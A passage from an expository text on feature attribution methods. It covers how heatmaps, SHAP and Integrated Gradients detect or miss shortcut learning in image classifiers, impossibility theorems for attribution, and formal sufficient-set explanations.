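For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the copyright tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The clustering showed that the classifier regularly used the tag to recognize horses, although the 20% figure came from inspecting the photographs.

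Clustering also exposed a shortcut that the neural network had learned. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network relied on it. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

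*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on networks with known shortcuts. The study used nine versions of five image collections, and in most of these the smallest group contained 10 of 1,000 pictures. SpRAy sorted the pictures well enough to be useful in five of the nine. It worked best on synthetic squares, where the shortcut was background brightness. It failed when the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender.

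Even the five successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could reproduce their results. In one test with watermarked faces, only 20% of the pictures in a small group belonged there.

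SpRAy also found a possible shortcut that the researchers hadn't planned. It grouped together a few microscope slides from one hospital, which all had a black bar across part of the image and, by chance, showed healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender did not test how much the network relied on the bar, so clustering seems better at suggesting possible shortcuts than at measuring how often a model uses them.

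### A controlled test with watermarks

A heatmap might highlight a tag because the model has learned to use it, or simply because the tag has sharp, bright edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- Informative watermarks: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
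- Balanced watermarks: the same watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- No watermarks.

They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog and a random cat in the right order.

| Training pictures | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
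|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the networks in the top row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. A good heatmap should distinguish these networks from the ones trained on balanced watermarks.

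Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. They ran every test picture through the networks with and without the watermark, and measured

relative importance = (average |attribution| in the watermark's area) / (average |attribution| in the whole picture).

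This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP with the ε-rule) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the network was trained on informative or balanced watermarks explained only 2–3%.

The 2–3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training because it comes from pictures with and without the watermark together. The presence of the watermark accounts for 61–70% of the variation in that comparison, so training explains roughly 5–10% of the rest. That is still far too little to tell from one heatmap whether a network has learned the shortcut.

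Training explained more, between 8% and 31%, when the researchers included the networks that had never seen a watermark. But those networks gave the watermark the highest relative importance. A user who took a highlighted watermark as a sign of shortcut learning would have been most suspicious of the networks that couldn't have learned the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's attribution depends mainly on its visual prominence. To test this further, they reversed the pixel encoding so that high values stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but the watermark now generally lowered the relative importance of its area for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule. If the baseline is zero, it changes from a black picture to a white one when the encoding is reversed, so bright pixels now get the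 low scores that dark pixels got before.

In another experiment, the shortcut was the lightness of the whole picture. Networks that had learned it had an AUROC of 0.97 when lightness was informative and 0.64 when it was balanced. The attributions to lightness again depended mostly on how light the test picture was. Deconvolution's attributions, however, changed with lightness only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

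These results may not extend to every use of attribution. Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of convolutional network and used the attribution methods' default settings. They also discarded the signs of the attributions, although with Integrated Gradients the signs can change with the model even when the absolute values don't.

The horse study offers some evidence that prominence doesn't explain everything. The tag was equally visible to both classifiers, but LRP highlighted it only for the one that used it. However, the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which may explain part of the contrast. The finding that one classifier used the tag doesn't depend on this comparison, because cutting out the tag or pasting it in changed that classifier's answers.

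### Why a true highlight may not show a shortcut

In the watermark experiment, some highlights may have been correct descriptions of the network. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, even though they had no chance to learn to associate it with dogs.

A network can also learn to use an uninformative mark as a suppressor, like age in the earlier blood pressure example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case:

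x1 = s + d, x2 = d, f = x1 − x2 = s.

We can think of s as the brightness that an animal gives to one pixel, and d as the brightness that a watermark adds. The pixel x1 shows both. The pixel x2 lies on a plain background, so it shows only the watermark, which the model subtracts from x1.

Suppose s = 1 and d = 2, so the pixel values are (3, 2). With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. Without the watermark, the pixel values are (1, 0), the attributions are 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. The watermark makes both attributions larger in absolute value without changing the output. The attribution of −2 is correct, because the model does use x2, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the watermark as evidence for one class.

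The example also shows why an intervention should remove the whole mark. If we erase the watermark from both pixels, the output stays at 1, which correctly indicates that the watermark isn't a shortcut. If we erase it only from the background pixel, the output rises to 3, which falsely suggests that the model relied on it.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as x1, which depends on both the animal and the watermark. The animal and the watermark are unrelated, but they become related once we know x1. If x1 = 3, for example, learning that d = 2 tells us that s = 1. A measure that considers each feature by itself gives the watermark no importance, because the watermark alone doesn't predict the label. One simple check is therefore to count how often the watermark occurs in each class. If it is equally common in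 all of them, it can't be a shortcut on its own.

Suppression probably wasn't the main reason for the bright watermarks in Clark and colleagues' maps. If it had been, the watermark should have received more importance in the networks trained on balanced watermarks than in the networks that had never seen one, but it received less. The distinction still matters for repairs because, as Clark and colleagues warn, forcing a network to stop using a suppressor could make it less accurate for no benefit.

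### Planting a feature the model has to use

Another way to test attribution methods is to add a mark to the training data and check whether the methods find it. Matching the mark to the label isn't enough, because the model may ignore the mark and use the original features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier benchmark in which each picture's background matched the animal. They found that a model could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background, so nobody could know in advance which one a correct heatmap should highlight.

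To avoid this problem, they took photographs of birds from pairs of similar species and replaced the labels with random ones. They then altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. Nothing else in the pictures predicted the label, so a model that ignored the alteration would be right only half of the time on average. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were over 95% accurate, and these must have relied almost entirely on the alteration.

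Nearly all of the attribution should therefore fall inside the area that the alteration could affect. Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close. SHAP did best. On average, 69% of its attribution fell inside the area, which covered 40% of the picture, so a pixel inside received about three times as much as one outside. Some of the remaining 31% may be legitimate, since a network can detect a brighter area by comparing it with its surroundings. But a user who didn't know about the alteration would have had to notice it among many other highlighted pixels.

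SHAP attributed more to watermarks in larger type, which a person would be most likely to notice without help. The maps also tended to be worse at showing that a network had classified a picture as negative because it had no watermark.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using the articles. They then looked at its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Some researchers use these weights as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

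### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In these tests the researchers knew where to look, but a developer often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks to estimate the stage of bone development.

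They verified that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to X-rays that lacked it and that each network had assigned to another class. They counted a network as relying on the tag if this changed its answer to the tag's class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if the rate was below 10% for every class and every mark they tested.

They then ran both kinds of network on pictures with the tag, and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table shows their SSIM similarity, where 1 means two maps are identical.

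| Pictures and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network was clean, and for dogs the differences were small. The clean network's gradient maps even resembled the ideal map more closely than those of the network that used the tag. These false alarms agree with Clark and colleagues' results. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

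Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. People who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group with a lower median, 2, received the warning and the results of a method that measures how strongly a concept named in advance affects the output.

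Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. They also objected to the similarity scores, because maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map in a simple test where perfect maps scored 1. Small differences in the table above may therefore reflect larger differences between the maps.

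They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network it came from, instead of measuring similarity. On pictures of simple shapes, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some pictures without the mark. For pictures of the class that the mark went with, it was right 84–90% of the time.

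People often couldn't see the differences. The classifier could find them because it had learned from many networks with the same known shortcut, but a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples. Still, the result suggests that better tools could get more information from heatmaps than people do by looking at them.

### Medical shortcuts

Medical images often come from several hospitals with different equipment and patients, so an irrelevant detail can easily predict a disease. Delzer and Bender recount that one network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that identified the hospital. These markers helped predict pneumonia because its rate differed between hospitals.

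Similar problems affected models for detecting COVID-19. In a 2021 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used attributions to help search for shortcuts in such models. Clark and colleagues cite the study as an example of poor performance on data where the learned associations no longer hold. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which examines shortcuts in recordings of patients' speech, describes a simpler test by Haynes and colleagues that doesn't need a heatmap. They covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some models detected COVID-19 just as well as before, so these models must have been using something outside the lungs.

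Delzer and Bender used breast cancer slides from two hospitals to measure how much a shortcut can reduce a network's accuracy. One hospital's slides were pinker and the other's more purple. They selected the training slides so that the color matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. The network correctly classified 99% of the validation slides, which had the same bias, but only 55.3% of test slides in which color and diagnosis were unrelated. In the worst of the four combinations of color and diagnosis, its accuracy was 9.2%.

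A heatmap is poorly suited to finding this kind of shortcut. Because the tint covers the tissue, the map could highlight the tissue whether the network recognizes cancer or the hospital, and a pathologist might approve of it in either case.

A collection of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles contained a shortcut that the researchers hadn't created. The task was to separate early follicles from growing ones, which experts do by looking at the layers of cells around them. Growing follicles are usually larger, and the network relied on size. It classified 84.5% of the test images correctly, but only 48.1% in the combination of size and stage where it did worst. The 48.1% is a rough estimate because the whole test set had only about 150 images.

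Delzer and Bender also compared ways of repairing the networks. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, doing best on six of the nine versions of their data. It alters each picture until the network's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. For the follicles, this raised the average accuracy over the four combinations from 72.5% to 83.9%. The method uses neither heatmaps nor labels for the shortcut. In the experiment, however, a network trained on unbiased data took the place of the expert, and the repair made no difference for one of the two versions of the cancer slides.

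### Suspect, map, intervene, retest

Heatmaps are most useful as one step in a longer check:

1. **Suspect something specific.** Count how often tags, hospital markers, scanner types and similar details occur in each class, and investigate those that are much more common in one. Heatmaps and clustering can add to the list, but so can looking through the pictures.
2. **Map it.** Compute attributions for pictures that contain the suspected mark, and for the class it goes with, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a network that is certain to use a known feature. If the method misses the feature there, its silence about the real network means little. Running the method on a clean network as well shows whether it highlights the mark regardless.
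3. **Intervene.** Remove the whole mark from pictures that have it, add it to pictures of other classes, and count how often the answer changes. Repeat this with a different mark of similar size and brightness, because a network may react to any unfamiliar object.
4. **Retest without the shortcut.** Measure accuracy on pictures in which the mark is absent or equally common in every class, and report it separately for each combination of mark and class.

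The intervention turns a suspicion into a verifiable claim. Suppose adding a tag to 200 randomly chosen pictures of other objects changes the model's answer to "horse" in 180 of them. We can say with 95% confidence that the tag would do this to roughly 85–94% of such pictures. A heatmap has no comparable error rate unless someone has measured how often the method highlights marks that networks use and how often it highlights marks they don't.

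If the answers don't change, the network isn't relying on that mark, but it may still be relying on other shortcuts. Retesting on data from other hospitals or cameras can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, because accuracy may fall even if no one knows why. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients, so the developer then has to return to the first step and look for a specific explanation.

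## Inferring from an attribution how the output would change

Even when an attribution is exact, a positive score on income doesn't imply that more income would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that income doesn't matter. People who receive only an attribution often draw these conclusions. A developer who suspects that the model relies on a watermark can instead erase the watermark and run the model again.

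Reading the sign this way can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.5 to the credit score for each standard deviation of income, and the baseline is the average applicant. Someone whose income is one standard deviation below average gets an attribution of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The negative number means this person scores half a point less than someone with average income, but more income would still raise the score.

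The sign can also depend on who else is in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example g(x) = x1 − x2², for a person at (16, 4) and independent features. The slope with respect to x2 is −8, so raising x2 lowers the output. The Shapley value of x2 is the population average of x2², minus 16. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, that average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. Widening the range to between 2 and 8 raises the average to 28 and the Shapley value to +12, although the model and the person are the same.

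### A case with one feature

When a model has only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, because the score must equal the output minus the average baseline output. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with baseline values of −0.866 and +0.866 equally likely. The output at x = 1 is 0. The outputs at the two baselines are about 1.616 and −0.116, which average 0.75. Every complete method therefore gives x an attribution of −0.75.

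The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. A user who lowered x because of its negative score, expecting a higher output, would get a lower one.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods. They treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model f behaves when feature j moves by at most δ from its present value, and has two competing hypotheses, such as:

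- H0: raising the feature lowers the output.
- H1: raising the feature raises the output.

The user sees the attribution Φ(f, x) and applies some rule h, where h(Φ(f, x)) is the probability of choosing H1. Two numbers describe how well the rule works in the worst case:

- Specificity is the smallest value of 1 − h(Φ(f, x)) among the models for which H0 is true.
- Sensitivity is the smallest value of h(Φ(f, x)) among the models for which H1 is true.

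Someone who ignores the attribution and chooses H1 with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. A rule is reliably better than guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), then feature j gets the same attribution as it would for f_j alone. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

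1. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave alike near x and differently elsewhere. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can compute those.
2. Some of the baseline values of feature j lie more than δ away from its present value.

Under these assumptions, every rule h satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

So no way of interpreting the scores, however sophisticated, is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof alters the model away from the input:

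1. Take a model that is a sum of functions of single features. Linearity and completeness together give a_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], where X_j varies over the baseline values.
2. Change f_j only at baseline values more than δ away from x_j. The first term stays the same, but the average can take any value, so a_j can too.
3. Take one model for which H0 is true and another for which H1 is true, and alter both in this way until their attributions are identical.
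4. The rule now chooses H1 with the same probability q for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q, so they add up to at most 1.

A ReLU network needs only one hidden unit for such an alteration. Let

f(x) = x + (c/0.9) · ReLU(0.9 − x),

with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. Above 0.9 the added term is zero, so the output equals x and the slope is 1 whatever c is. But the output at the baseline is c, so the attribution is 1 − c. It is 1 for c = 0, zero for c = 1 and −2 for c = 3. These three networks treat every applicant with an income above 0.9 identically.

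### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem describes the worst case. It proves that a rich class contains models that mislead the user, but not that training usually produces them.

The one-feature case shows that an attribution can mislead even when the model isn't contrived. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the same input and baselines as before. The attribution is 0.25a − 1, which is positive when a > 4, and the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 0.5. So their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

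The attribution's sign contributes almost nothing to the 69% accuracy, because it is negative unless a exceeds 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Someone who always answered "negative" without looking at the attribution would do just as well. The size of the attribution is more useful, but only to someone who knows the formula and can use it to work out a from the score, and then the exact slope.

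*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* tested whether attributions could answer practical questions about networks that nobody had altered to mislead. The questions included which way to move a feature to get a better output and whether a feature matters at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, did better on tabular data but not on images. One likely reason is that an image network's gradient can change sharply between pictures that look the same to a person.

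These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than unusual functions. They don't show that SHAP fails on every network, and anyone with access to a model can measure how often SHAP's signs are right for the changes they care about.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for patterns of internal activity in a language model with the measured effects of interventions. The SHAP rankings did not match the measured effects. Scores computed for a single input predicted the direction of an effect better than scores for the model as a whole. They were also better at identifying which patterns mattered, but that advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for which patterns were active.

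### When a score of zero hides a feature

A single zero may come from an unlucky baseline, like c = 1 above. Developers therefore often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this can fail too, because a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every case in the data and still affect the output.

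Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but six numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose a bank has three equally common kinds of applicant: renters with a low income, renters with a middle income, and owners with a high income. Its model also computes scores for combinations that never occur:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 6 | 4 | 5 (never occurs) |
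| Owner | 0 (never occurs) | 10 (never occurs) | 5 |

The two kinds of renter differ only in income, but the model gives them scores of 6 and 4, so it uses income. But SHAP with marginal draws gives income a value of zero for all three kinds of applicant.

For the low-income renter, the calculation starts from an average score of 5. If income enters first, the score becomes ⅔ · 6 + ⅓ · 0 = 4, because two thirds of applicants rent, so income gets −1. If housing enters first, the average over the three income levels for renters is 5, and adding income raises it to 6, so income gets +1. The two cancel, leaving income with an attribution of 0. This hides income's effect on real applicants, because the calculation includes the score of 0 for a low-income owner, who doesn't exist.

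As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that the developer shuffle each column of the data separately before running SHAP, so that the rows include combinations of values that never occur in the original data. In the example, income then gets −3 for low-income owners and +3 for middle-income owners, so its average absolute SHAP value is no longer zero.

They prove that if a feature's exact SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the feature has no effect on the output for any of them. If the average over the shuffled data is small, discarding the feature has only a small effect. This guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even where it approximates Shapley values badly. The check can miss features that are safe to discard, because a feature that matters only for impossible applicants also gets a nonzero average.

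### A rising plot and a falling prediction

People also commonly plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself. If the SHAP values for age are higher for 53-year-old patients than for 43-year-old ones, a doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for a 43-year-old if that patient were older. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives a counterexample from a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but when the researchers increased only the age of one of these patients, the predicted risk fell.

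The prediction is the sum of all the SHAP values plus the average prediction, but the plot shows only the values for age. Changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages.

The doctor's interpretation is correct for additive models, in which the output is a sum of functions of single features. In these models, the SHAP value for age depends only on age, and the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with age. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for groups of similar patients. Suppose that, for each of the d features, the variance of its SHAP value among patients with the same value of that feature averages at most ε. Then some additive model matches the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε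 = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1.

They propose giving users an "explanation card" that lists the conclusions an explanation supports. For the SHAP plot, the provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbors, varies the age of each, and draws a band from the smallest to the largest resulting change in the prediction. The doctor can use the plot to predict what a change in age would do only if the band is narrow. The band comes from running the model on altered patient data, so the card's description of the effect of age doesn't depend on SHAP.

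### Which models escape the problem

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because changing a linear model in one place changes it everywhere. Dividing a feature's attribution, w_i · (x_i − x′_i), by its difference from the baseline, x_i − x′_i, gives the weight w_i and so the effect of any change to that feature. This works only if the feature differs from its baseline value and the user knows that the model is linear.

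Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later extended this work in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asking what a user must know about a model before an explanation can reveal anything new. They don't require the method to be complete or linear, so their results also cover plain gradients. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behavior on other inputs that the prediction alone does not.

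By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is smooth, or only that it is smooth and no steeper than some limit. Such a function can have any allowed slope at x and change direction arbitrarily close to x. The gradient still correctly describes the effect of a very small change, but the user can't tell from it how small the change has to be.

A limit on how fast the slope can change solves this. For f(x) = x² − x, the slope is 1 at x = 1 and changes by 2 for each unit of x, so a step of size h from there changes the output by h, to within h². A step of 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Verifying this range requires knowing the limit of 2, which can't be read from the gradient at x = 1.

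Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for SHAP. It is informative for decision trees when their depth is limited, but not when it is unrestricted. It is also uninformative for additive models built from trees of unrestricted depth, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. Knowing how much age contributes at 43 doesn't limit how much it could contribute at 44, because the function could jump in between. For these models, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative.

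These negative results use a strict standard, counting only behavior that an explanation rules out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some behavior unlikely. Their positive results are also limited, because an informative explanation may still not answer the user's question. A real network has a fixed size, so its output can't bend arbitrarily often as the input changes, but users rarely know a limit on the number of bends that is tight enough to be useful.

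The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also doesn't apply to the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, because the method is neither complete nor linear. Its scores have meaning only relative to each other, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, and a score of zero can't mean that a part has no effect. Falling outside the theorem isn't evidence that users can predict changes in the output from the method's scores.

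### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For a loan applicant who wants a higher score, this could work as follows:

1. State the claim, including the range. For example: "For changes in income of up to 10%, raising it gives a higher average score than lowering it."
2. Draw random increases and decreases within that range, leave the other features alone, and run the model on each altered application.
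3. Compare the average scores, and report the margin of error.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If scores lie between 0 and 1, 738 random runs are enough to estimate one average to within 0.05 with at least 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. LIME used 5,000 altered copies of the input for a single explanation, so querying the model directly doesn't necessarily take more compute than producing an attribution.

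Testing whether a feature matters can take even fewer runs. If 59 random changes to income all leave the score unchanged, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such changes would affect it. But no number of random runs can prove that none would, because the exception may be a value nobody tried. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so claims about every input in a range need a proof about the model.

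Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the auditor already knows what kind of model is being audited. *XAudit* (2022) studied audits that test whether a decision is sensitive to a particular feature. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the answer includes a counterfactual, the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. The shortest path to a linear boundary is perpendicular to it, so the counterfactual changes exactly those features whose weights aren't zero. For a decision tree, if each answer includes the path to the decision, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree in the worst case.

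Querying the model directly requires access to it, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have. Changing one feature alone can create an implausible applicant, so the range in the first step should cover only changes that could really happen. If higher income normally comes with longer employment, the tester may need to change both together, and the result is then their joint effect.

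## Proving which features are enough to fix a decision

Testing a model on random inputs can miss an exception, so researchers in formal explainability look for proofs that cover every input in a range. They ask which features are enough to fix the decision, whatever values the others have, rather than how much each feature contributes.

### Sufficient and minimal sets

The user chooses a decision, such as "the output equals 1", and a range of inputs to cover. For an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if every input x′ in the range with x′_i = x_i for all i in S gets the same decision as x. The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Minimal sufficient sets are also called "abductive explanations", "prime implicants" and "sufficient reasons".

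A simple algorithm finds one:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in the range. Features freed earlier stay free.
3. Use a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, to check whether any values of the free features change the decision.
4. If none do, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the set.

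One pass through the features is enough, because if freeing a feature early in the process would allow the decision to change, freeing it later would too, since more features are free by then.

For the credit applicant at (3, 1), let the range be all incomes and savings of zero or more. If we free income first, the score stays at 1, because savings alone are enough for the maximum. If we then free savings, the score can fall to 0 at (0, 0), so savings must stay fixed and the algorithm returns {savings}. If we free savings first, it returns {income}. Either feature alone is therefore enough to fix the decision.

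The Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) don't contain this information. The model that multiplies its two inputs has the same Shapley values at (1, 1), but changing either feature alone changes its output, so its only minimal sufficient set contains both features.

A feature's absence from one minimal set doesn't mean that the model ignores it, as {savings} shows. A decision can also have many minimal sets. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, any ten conditions form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets.

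### The case against Shapley values

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argued that Shapley values can mislead people because they sometimes rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

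| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, while fixing x2 doesn't, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are. The Shapley values are

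φ_1 = ½ · (1 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1.25) = 0,

φ_2 = ½ · (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The feature that fixes the decision gets zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The problem is less frequent for individual inputs. Their counts work out to about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature had the largest value in under 0.2% of combinations. Nobody would train a model to compute most of these functions.

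The critics have since extended the argument to other kinds of model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found similar problems in publicly available decision trees, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous functions that have them too.

The journal version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives the example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Two decision trees both predict one activity for every honors student. They differ only in their predictions for arts students without honors, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. For an honors student in the sciences, the Shapley value of honors is 0 in the first tree and about 0.28 in the second, where it ranks first. Changing the predictions for quite different students changes this student's explanation, much as changes far from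 the input do in the impossibility theorem.

### Replies and repairs

In response to the objection that Shapley values and sufficient sets measure different things, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature with no role in fixing the decision should get no importance. They add that these irrelevant features also have no role in changing the decision, because they never appear in a smallest set of features whose change would alter it.

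In the two-feature example, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so 0.25 is a correct average effect. But it doesn't mean that the decision depended on x2. The counterexamples rule out that reading, though Shapley values can still be used to divide up a difference from the average.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics narrow their objection to the choice of v, the function that gives the value of each set of features, and no longer fault Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example this gives (1, 0), as they want. However, it still gives (0.5, 0.5) both for the credit applicant, where either feature is enough, and for the multiplying model, where both are necessary.

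*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes a different score, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain a given feature. This score does separate the two cases: it is (0.5, 0.5) for the credit applicant and (1, 1) for the multiplying model. But computing it exactly requires finding all the minimal sufficient sets, and there may be far too many to list.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores based on the new v, with the ordinary SHAP software. They rated the tools' agreement on the five highest-ranked features from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average agreement ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data. Low agreement also doesn't show which tool is more useful, since the comparison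 treats their own score as the standard.

For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This makes it faster than SHAP, averaging 49 seconds per digit compared with 281, but a set of features that passes may fail on an input outside the sample. The scores therefore lack the guarantee of sufficiency that motivated them.

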